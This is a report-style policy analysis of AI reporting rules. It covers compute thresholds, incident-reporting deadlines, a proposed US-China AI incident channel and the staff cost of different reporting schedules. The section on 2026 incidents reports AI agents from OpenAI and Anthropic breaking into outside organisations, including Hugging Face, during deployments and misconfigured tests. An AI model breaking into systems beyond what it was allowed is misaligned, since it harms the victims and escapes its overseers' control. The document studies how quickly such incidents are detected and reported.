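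The European notification can come much earlier. Its two-week deadline runs from when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks may start before training begins. The dispute over Iran's plant at Fordow was also about whether an early or a late trigger for notification applied.

The quarterly summaries also have a weakness that the earlier treaties addressed. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter seems to have nothing to send, and the law does not require a null return. A developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses these risks, so a long silence would be hard to justify, but officials would first have to notice it. California also lets the developer replace the three-month interval with another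 reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, whereas New York and Illinois require the office's agreement.

These laws also rely on past revenue, counting a developer as large if it took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and released a leading model in February 2027 would stay outside the heavier rules, including the quarterly summaries, until at least January 2028, however much it earned in 2027. It would still have to file incident reports, which are required of every developer above the compute threshold.

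### The yearly report that became too slow

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing governments have to a shared yearly account of AI, though it is not a declaration by any state. More than 100 independent experts review the published research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The work is backed by over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, and the countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The first edition came out in January 2025.

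By October 2025, the leaders of the International AI Safety Report had decided that one edition a year was not enough. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025). In January, models trained to reason through problems step by step were a recent development with uncertain implications. Nine months later, millions of people used them daily. Over the same period, the leading score rose from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days.

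They also cited a study in which the best systems' 50% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, doubling every four and a half months or less.

The remedy was a shorter publication called a Key Update. One on capabilities and risks appeared on 15 October 2025, and another on technical safeguards and risk management on 25 November. The October update was already out of date when it was published. It reported that leading systems could complete over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40% at the start of the year. *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), the press release announcing it, put the figure above 70%.

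The second full edition followed in February 2026, making three publications within four months, after a gap of more than eight months. An Australian government page, revised on 1 June 2026 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025)), still counted two updates since the first edition. The yearly edition has remained the baseline, with narrower updates in between when the report's leaders thought the subject had changed enough.

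The updates were easier to arrange than more frequent declarations would be. They covered selected topics, so the team did not have to repeat the whole review. They required no treaty amendment or vote, and no government had to disclose anything, because the updates drew on evidence that was already public. This is good evidence that governments will accept a common text more than once a year, but not much evidence about whether they would answer each other's questions more often.

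### How the compute thresholds have aged

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the Commission thought it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from an October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its plan for quarterly federal reports never took effect, but the states kept the threshold.

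*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also estimates that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A fixed threshold that once covered only the leaders thus gradually comes to cover most serious developers, and officials have to read more reports about models that no longer matter much.

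A strong model can also fall below a threshold based on training computation. Bengio and his co-authors wrote that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. Developers improved models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems, and by letting models do more computation while answering. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

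The state laws partly account for this. They count computation used for reinforcement learning and other modifications after the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Computation that a model uses while answering doesn't count, because it isn't training.

A rough calculation shows how far a fixed number can drift. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If a certain ability needed C operations at the start, then after *m* months it needs

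computation needed = C × 2^(−m/8)

The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, 38 months after the executive order of October 2023. Over that time, the computation required for the same performance falls by a factor of about 27, so what took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10^24 at the end, below even the European threshold. With the slowest halving time in the range, 14 months, the figure would be about 1.5 × 10^25, still far below the American threshold. The estimate extrapolates from pre-2024 language tests and ignores extra computation at the time of use, which would widen the gap.

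Regulators must also decide what to measure. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected definitions from laws, standards and research and found 83 for AI systems and related terms but only 43 for models. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other parts, such as an interface. A company can make a product much more capable by connecting the same model to better tools, and a threshold based only on the model's training will not capture the improvement.

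### Who may change the numbers

The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. This resembles tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization, except that a single body writes the change. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission left the threshold at 10^25 in its July 2025 guidelines and appears not to have amended it since.

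In the American states, only the legislature can change the definitions, but officials must review them.

| Jurisdiction | Who reviews | First due | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Commission | No fixed date for the threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California | Department of Technology, yearly | By 1 January 2027 | Legislature |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly | 1 January 2028 | Legislature |
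| Illinois | Emergency management agency, yearly | By 1 January 2029 | Legislature |

California gives its reviewers the most detailed instructions. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether people other than the developer can verify the result. A test based on computation meets the first two criteria fairly well but the third less well, because outsiders usually have to estimate the computation used in a training run from hardware, time and whatever the company has published. States checking each other's declarations would have the same difficulty.

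No scheduled state review fell due before December 2026, but New York's lawmakers have already rewritten their categories once. The RAISE Act originally applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment 98 days later, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's definition of a covered model and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California's law, replaced a computation test for large developers with the revenue test.

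Illinois was faster still. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that a senator filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026 and that the House passed the bill 110–0 on 27 May. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost 20 months to put a nerve agent on a list after the change was proposed.

But both states changed their categories to match California's, not because the technology had advanced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory model, which is convenient for companies that would otherwise face conflicting tests. The drawback is that three statutes now contain a number from 2023. If California's reviewers recommend a new one, its legislature must either adopt a different number from the other states or wait for them to change theirs. As more governments share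 a definition, changing it becomes more like revising a treaty.

Federal law could also replace all three. California's statute gives way where federal law pre-empts it, and the state may let developers satisfy its incident rules by complying with an equivalent federal rule. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White see New York's separate 72-hour standard as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Any foreign government relying on data from these laws would have to plan for the possibility that they disappear.

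### What a government could pass on

Companies that fail to report can be fined. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, and in New York and Illinois it rises to $3 million after a first violation. Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day without a current disclosure statement. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, with access to unredacted versions of the documents they have published. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) gives a reason for such audits, reporting that twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025 but that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify. No one can fine a state for sending its rival no information, so even if every company reported on time, that would not predict how governments behave.

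Another problem in the United States is that the information would go to state governments, while the federal government would conduct any exchange. Developers report to an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York and an emergency agency in Illinois. California's officials may send incident reports to the federal government but don't have to, and they must first consider trade secrets and national security. Unless companies had reported directly to the federal government, a president who wanted to declare recent AI incidents to China would depend partly on what the three states chose to forward.

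The reports that companies file quickly are also confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. From 1 January 2027, the public gets an anonymised, aggregated digest each year. An incident that officials review in mid-January 2027 may first appear in the January 2028 digest, without the company's name. An exchange between states based on these digests would therefore be annual, however quickly companies filed their reports.

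Foreign governments can read the public reports that developers publish at release, so exchanging those would add little beyond a government's assurance that they are true. The summaries of internal use would add much more, but companies write them for officials who have promised to keep them confidential, and many would probably write less if a copy went to a rival state. A government could instead share less revealing facts, such as the number of training runs above a threshold, or a dated notice that a serious incident has occurred and is under control.

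These laws mostly do not cover government use. The definitions of catastrophic risk in the US state laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A rival country would worry most about those uses, and to report on them a government would have to collect the information from its own armed forces and intelligence agencies.

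## How long warnings took in the AI incidents of 2026

The shortest legal deadlines for reporting an AI incident are measured in hours, but most start only when someone at the company learns of it. The law doesn't limit how long that takes. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it can be.

Four dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the developer noticed, when the people affected or a government heard, and when the public heard. The time a victim or government has to wait is

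warning delay = detection delay + reporting delay

where the detection delay runs from the event until the developer notices, and the reporting delay from then until the warning arrives. A deadline can shorten only the reporting delay.

### Counting the days

On 18 June 2026, an AI system was involved in an incident at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The system's developer noticed in August, 44 to 74 days later, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, another 10 to 40 days after that. Detection therefore accounted for at least half of the 84-day delay, and possibly almost nine tenths.

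Warnings came faster in the best-known incident of the year. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the company found on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood published reports with fuller explanations on 26 August.

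On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident in a test it had run in May. In both cases, at least three months passed between the earliest event and the announcement.

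| Incident | Event | Later step | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Developer notices, August | 44 to 74 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Australian government hears, 10 September | 84 |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face goes public, 16 July | 3 from the end of the attack |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents, 20 July | 7 from the end |
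| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Detailed reports, 26 August | 44 from the end |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic's disclosure, 30 July | 91 to 120 for an April event |
| Google's test | May | Google's confirmation, September | 93 to 152 |

A publication date alone doesn't show how much of the time was spent noticing the problem and how much was spent investigating it, warning the victims or drafting an announcement. The Anthropic and Google figures are therefore upper limits on the detection delay. Only the Medicare and Hugging Face cases have dates that separate detection from the later steps. Some delay after detection may be justified, for instance while a victim closes the hole that let the intruder in.

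Four cases are also too few for a reliable average, and they are probably not typical, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and admitted. An incident from October 2026 that its developer takes six months to notice will not appear in any count made this year. Lists compiled soon after the events therefore leave out the slowest detections and make developers look quicker to notice incidents than they are.

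### What a deadline could have changed

The Medicare case is the easiest one for comparing different deadlines. If the developer had been required to notify the Australian government within a fixed time of noticing the incident, the notice would have been due by the dates in the table, which depend on whether the developer noticed on the first or last day of August.

| Deadline after noticing | Due if noticed on 1 August | Days after the event | Due if noticed on 31 August | Days after the event |
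|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August | 45 | 1 September | 75 |
| 72 hours | 4 August | 47 | 3 September | 77 |
| 15 days | 16 August | 59 | 15 September | 89 |
| What happened | 10 September | 84 | 10 September | 84 |

If the developer noticed the incident at the end of August, its notice on 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline. If it noticed at the start of August, a 72-hour rule would have brought the warning forward by a worthwhile 37 days. A 24-hour rule would have gained only two more days, and even an instant notice would have come at least six weeks after the event. Halving the time the developer took to notice would have saved between 22 and 37 days. Beyond a certain point, then, a government gains more by requiring companies to monitor their systems and read their logs than by shortening the deadline again.

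In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed before the developer did, so another way to shorten detection is to have victims report. China's cybersecurity rules already require network operators to do this. If a foreign AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could know within hours of the company noticing, while the government of the country the agent came from might still know nothing.

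Asking the other government would not always help. Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, and on 16 July Beijing had asked Washington whether American agents were behind the attack. Under a 48-hour limit like the one in the Vienna Document, the answer would have been due on 18 July, two days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Washington could have denied it in good faith and then had to withdraw the denial while Beijing was deciding whether the attack was deliberate. An official inquiry might have made OpenAI look sooner. Even so, it would have been safer for Washington to reply that it was still checking, and a short deadline makes a denial more tempting.

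### What a yearly exchange would have shown

A declaration dated 1 January 2026 would not have mentioned any of these events. It could not have named Claude Opus 4.7, one of the Anthropic models involved, because Anthropic did not release the previous version until February.

The next annual exchange would have covered these incidents if it had a category for them. If data were due on 15 December, as on the Vienna calendar, other governments would have learned of the Medicare incident 180 days after it happened. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer model, since its form B covers unusual outbreaks in the previous calendar year. A return for 2026 would be due on 15 April 2027, 301 days after the Medicare incident and 217 days after the Australian government heard of it. By then the other three incidents would have been public for more than six months.

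Such a return would be worthless as a warning but could still be useful as a check. If each state listed every incident of the year with its four dates, readers could see how long each country's developers took to notice and whether an earlier notification was missing. Australia could compare the entry for 18 June with what it heard in September.

The late filing date is a weakness when a return describes fast-moving capabilities, but it is an advantage for reporting incidents. An incident on 31 December would still get into the April return if the developer noticed it within 105 days. If the deadline were 15 January, a mid-December incident that took as long to notice as the Medicare one would not appear until the next year's return.

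### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are now trying to set up something faster than a yearly exchange. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that, after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Little followed until September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, in New York a few days before a summit in Washington.

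On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. By the next day he was describing it as agreed. 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong broadcaster, reports that he told CNBC both sides had accepted a hotline or "incident line", and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

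Beijing was more reserved at first. At a briefing on 24 September, the commerce ministry confirmed that He and Bessent had led a first dialogue on AI and promised close communication about next steps. It did not mention a hotline, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's account of the briefing (*商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026).

The White House announced the US-China AI safety channel in a fact sheet on 25 September. The next day, both governments said they had agreed to establish it and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House promised that the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

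Bessent gave the fullest public description in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes a channel through which either government could quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

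Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The announcements that followed were about other things. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but much less specific.

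Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue would be on 27 November, and that the two countries were preparing for it through their trade talks. No account of its results seems to have appeared. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

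### What the two sides have settled

After more than two months, the public record shows that the governments agreed to have a channel but includes very little about how to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have agreed on more in private.

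| Question | Public position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Both governments say they have agreed to set one up |
| Who leads the dialogue? | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng |
| What triggers an alert? | A "serious" incident, without a public definition |
| How soon must the alert go out? | Quickly, with no number of hours or days |
| Who sends and receives it? | No public list of names or offices |
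| What must the receiver do? | No public procedure |
| How do companies pass on what they know? | No public arrangement |

The trigger for sending a warning matters most, and its wording has already changed. On 20 September it was an incident that could threaten national security, and in November it was a serious incident involving the sender's models. The break-in at Hugging Face easily fits the second description, but whether it fits the first depends on how important a government thinks a company that hosts AI models is to national security. An official who read the first description narrowly could have decided that no warning was needed.

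Bessent's November wording also puts the duty on the government whose company built the model. That is sensible when the developer notices an incident first, but it leaves out cases where the victim does. It is also unclear how the duty would apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the developer and Beijing may both be unaware of the attack.

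A channel between the United States and China would also not have warned Australia about its Medicare portal. Those two countries make the most powerful models, so they are the most likely to have warnings to send, but the victims can be in any country.

### Whether governments would have anything to send

In their October column *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, argue that the two governments have taken the steps in the wrong order. They point out that leading AI companies in the two countries do not currently give their governments the information that a channel would carry, so an official willing to use a working channel could still have nothing to report.

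No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In September, leading companies signed a White House accord that commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. A new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report breaches and hacks to the government, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding.

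Lee and Hedlin also doubt that the US government could check what companies told it. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in the year covered by Stanford's 2026 AI Index and British developers released one.

China has the opposite problem. The state can demand almost anything from its technology companies, but it divides supervision among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the science ministry and others, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the people with that skill work at private research institutes, which cannot require a company to open its internal logs or give access to its best models. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss holding back the most advanced releases, but there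 is no single specialised body to which an incident would naturally be reported.

The argument is strong on legal duties but slightly overstated if it means that governments would know nothing. California has required incident reports since January, although its officials need not pass them to Washington, and the state's definition of an incident excludes most break-ins in which nobody is hurt. Companies also disclose incidents without a federal duty to do so. Anyone, including officials in Beijing, could read Anthropic's announcement of 30 July, but it came at least three months after the earliest tests. A hotline would be of no use to a government that relied on such late announcements.

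The dates also limit what their remedy could achieve. They want binding testing rules and independent auditors in the United States and, in China, a better match between the agencies with authority and those with expertise. A duty to report would have alerted a government to the Medicare incident sooner, but not before the developer noticed it in August. Rules on testing and auditing might have done more if they had led the developer to examine its records in June.

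### Calls that nobody answers

Others doubt that the channel would work in a crisis even if both governments had the facts. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The Straits Times also cites a 1999 case in which American officials could not reach their counterparts after American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. China has also interrupted regular talks, suspending several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

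Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that a notification system requires the two countries to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. He said named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents would help to establish facts and intentions early, when the danger lies in misjudging them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that such a measure was easily achievable but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively.

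Kimmel accepts the record but still favours talks on subjects where the two governments' interests overlap. He asked veterans of official talks with China, and a second group involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible subjects for a dialogue. The veterans saw a better than even chance of productive talks only on nuclear risk and on using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about almost every subject. The veterans have seen more agreements fail, so their doubts deserve weight, though their experience comes mostly from other subjects.

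The balloon call may also be an imperfect guide to an AI channel. Austin wanted a conversation, which required Beijing to take part. A notice serves much of its purpose once it arrives, even if nobody replies, which may be one reason Russia and the United States said they would keep announcing missile launches after New START broke down. Beijing also had a reason not to answer in 2023, because Washington was the aggrieved party and Beijing would have had to explain itself. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would be anxious to explain, and Beijing would have good reason to listen, if only to decide how to respond.

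The more likely failure is that nobody sends the notice, which would leave the other side with a silence it could not interpret.

There is some evidence that contacts between the Chinese and US militaries have improved since 2023. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that they held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and talks on safety at sea later that month. Meetings in a calm period are weak evidence of how either side would behave in a crisis.

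The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it runs through the trade talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the U.S. Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. If the trade talks broke down, the officials who had just stopped talking about tariffs would also be responsible for the AI channel.

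## What more frequent reporting costs

More frequent reporting has drawbacks even when relations are good. Staff have to compile and check each report, and other staff have to read it. Each report also reveals something about the sender to a rival, some reports cause false alarms, and each added deadline is another that a state can miss. No states yet exchange declarations on frontier models, so nobody can have measured these drawbacks directly. The closest figures come from rules under which companies report to their own government, and most of those figures concern staff time.

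### The American plan for quarterly reports

In September 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that the largest AI developers report to it every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). The draft rule covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and any computing cluster with very fast internal links that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email the bureau a list of such activities planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

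The bureau tried to limit the work. After a first full report, a company would report only additions and changes, and a company with nothing to report would send a null return. After seven null returns in a row, it could stop filing. The bureau preferred fixed dates because companies could plan for them.

It estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies would be above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computing and internet companies, said this "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also found the estimate too low. A report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, safety testing, sales forecasting and the legal department. If those five teams shared 83 hours equally,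 each would have about two working days, which seems short for describing a company's most sensitive project of the year.

Both groups wanted fewer reports, with CCIA asking for one or two a year and the Chamber for one. The estimate of 333 hours is therefore probably low, but neither group offered its own figure, so the comments do not show by how much.

The follow-up deadlines explain part of the dispute. A company would have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify it. If the bureau sent its messages without delay, a report filed on 15 April could be settled by 5 June, 40 days before the next report was due. CCIA wanted 60 days for the initial answer, which would move the end to 5 July and leave only ten days before the next report.

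The rule was never tested. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The bureau does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance since then as "executive and voluntary".

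A Commerce Department notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimated that 725 American respondents spend 15,815 hours a year on declarations and reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That is about 22 hours each, and a single response takes between ten minutes and 12 hours. The AI rule would have taken each developer about 15 times as long, probably because a chemical company can take its figures from records it already keeps, while the AI rule required explanations. Even so, the AI rule's total was less than a third of the hours American industry spends on the chemical treaty. Whatever the interval, an AI exchange would probably take the most work in its first year, as the biological weapons returns do.

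### The cost of being ready to report

A much larger American scheme gives an idea of what event-triggered reporting costs. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2024), estimated that its draft rule would cover 316,244 organisations and cost $2.6 billion between 2023 and 2033, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion.

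Over those 11 years CISA expected 210,525 reports, or two for every three organisations. Most organisations would therefore never file one, but all of them would have to learn the rule. CISA expected learning the rule to be industry's largest cost, followed by preserving data and records, and then by reporting. Counting only the reports can therefore understate the cost of an event-triggered duty.

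Reading the reports is expensive too. The government's share of the cost comes to about $5,700 per report. SecurityWeek reported that CISA expected about 25,000 reports a year and had asked for $116 million for the programme, or about $4,600 per report. Both figures are forecasts and include technology as well as staff. The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours covered only the companies' time, but CCIA pointed out that the bureau would also have to review large amounts of information quickly.

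CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final CIRCIA rule. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the White House began reviewing the rule on 1 October and had not finished by 10 November. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule should take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law.

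### Comparing three schedules

A small example shows how the schedules compare. Suppose a country has five frontier developers and one government office that receives their reports. The assumptions are:

- Every schedule includes one full declaration a year, which takes a developer 150 hours to compile and the office 40 hours to read and query.
- The quarterly schedule adds three change-only updates a year, each taking the developer 60 hours and the office 15. A developer then spends 330 hours a year, close to the Commerce Department's 333.
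- The event-triggered schedule adds notices in place of the updates. Each takes the developer 25 hours, including legal review, and the office 10.
- Under the event-triggered schedule, each developer also spends 100 hours a year checking whether anything reportable has happened. The office spends 250 hours a year, one hour each working day, on keeping someone available.

Only the 330 hours rest on a published estimate. The others are guesses, chosen to show how the parts fit together.

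| Schedule | Developers' hours | Office's hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly only | 750 | 200 | 950 |
| Quarterly | 1,650 | 425 | 2,075 |
| Event-triggered, no events | 1,250 | 450 | 1,700 |
| Event-triggered, 1 notice per developer | 1,375 | 500 | 1,875 |
| Event-triggered, 2 notices per developer | 1,500 | 550 | 2,050 |
| Event-triggered, 4 notices per developer | 1,750 | 650 | 2,400 |
| Event-triggered, 12 notices per developer | 2,750 | 1,050 | 3,800 |

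The quarterly updates cost 225 hours per developer, counting both sides. Watching for events costs 150 hours per developer before anything happens, and each notice adds 35. The two schedules cost the same when

notices per developer per year = (225 − 150) / 35 ≈ 2.1

Event-triggered reporting is the more burdensome schedule from the third notice on. Whether a country reaches that point depends mostly on what triggers a notice. Four AI incidents in 2026 were serious enough to attract wide attention. If each had required one notice from these five developers, the notices would have taken 1,840 hours in total, less than the quarterly schedule. If every new model required a notice, Google alone would have sent three in ten days in November.

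The result would change little if the industry groups are right about the hours. Doubling every developer figure moves the break-even point only from 2.1 notices to 2.6, because notices and monitoring become more expensive along with the updates. The number of developers matters more. With 15 developers, the break-even point rises to 3.1 because they share the office's standby time. With two, it falls to zero, and the country would pay at least as much for event-triggered reporting as for quarterly reporting even in a year without events.

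A short form has the largest effect. The Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2018) estimated that certain filings on chemical exports take 36 minutes each. If an AI notice took the developer and the office one hour each, event-triggered reporting would still take less time for up to 37 notices per developer a year. Such a notice could give a model's name, a date and a category, leaving the details for the yearly declaration.

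The example assumes an office that works normal hours. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, more than four times the total for the quarterly schedule. A government that wanted warnings within hours would therefore do better to send them to a crisis centre that already has a night shift. The example may also underestimate the office's reading time, since the government bears nearly half the cost of CIRCIA.

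Even the row with the most work in the table comes to only about two full-time jobs, spread over five companies and an office. The hours are a weak objection for companies that spend billions on computing, but they matter more for a small foreign ministry.

### Small administrations

Each state in an exchange also has to read what the others send. In 2023, 104 parties filed returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. An official who spent half a day on each of the other 103 returns would need about 51 working days a year. If returns were quarterly, that would rise to about 206 days, which is close to a full-time job. Few ministries would create that post, so more frequent returns would mostly go unread.

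In the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2011), the Dutch delegation warned that budget and personnel cuts could make it hard for many states to take on more staff-intensive measures. Germany, which wanted more reform, also asked the others to consider cost-effectiveness. Both were rich countries with professional verification staff. Their statements were about new measures in general, so they do not show what a shorter interval alone would have cost.

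The simplest way to reduce this work is to report only changes. In the example, the schedule takes 2,075 hours with change-only reports, about 45% less than the 3,800 hours it would take if each quarterly report were a full declaration. These hours are assumed, but several treaties already allow this method. It does little for states that never file. The biological weapons forms have long had a tick-box for it, and participation is still low.

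Another proposal is to ask less of small participants, but exceptions can undo this, as CIRCIA shows. National Law Review expects the final rule to generally exempt small businesses but still cover some of them. Under the draft, 310,855 of the 316,244 covered organisations (98%) counted as small, according to CRN's *CISA*. A size tier would change little for AI developers, because the Commerce Department expected its quarterly rule to cover only large, well-funded companies. It could work better for states, since a country without a frontier developer could send a null return once a year and receive the others' notices without having to send its own.

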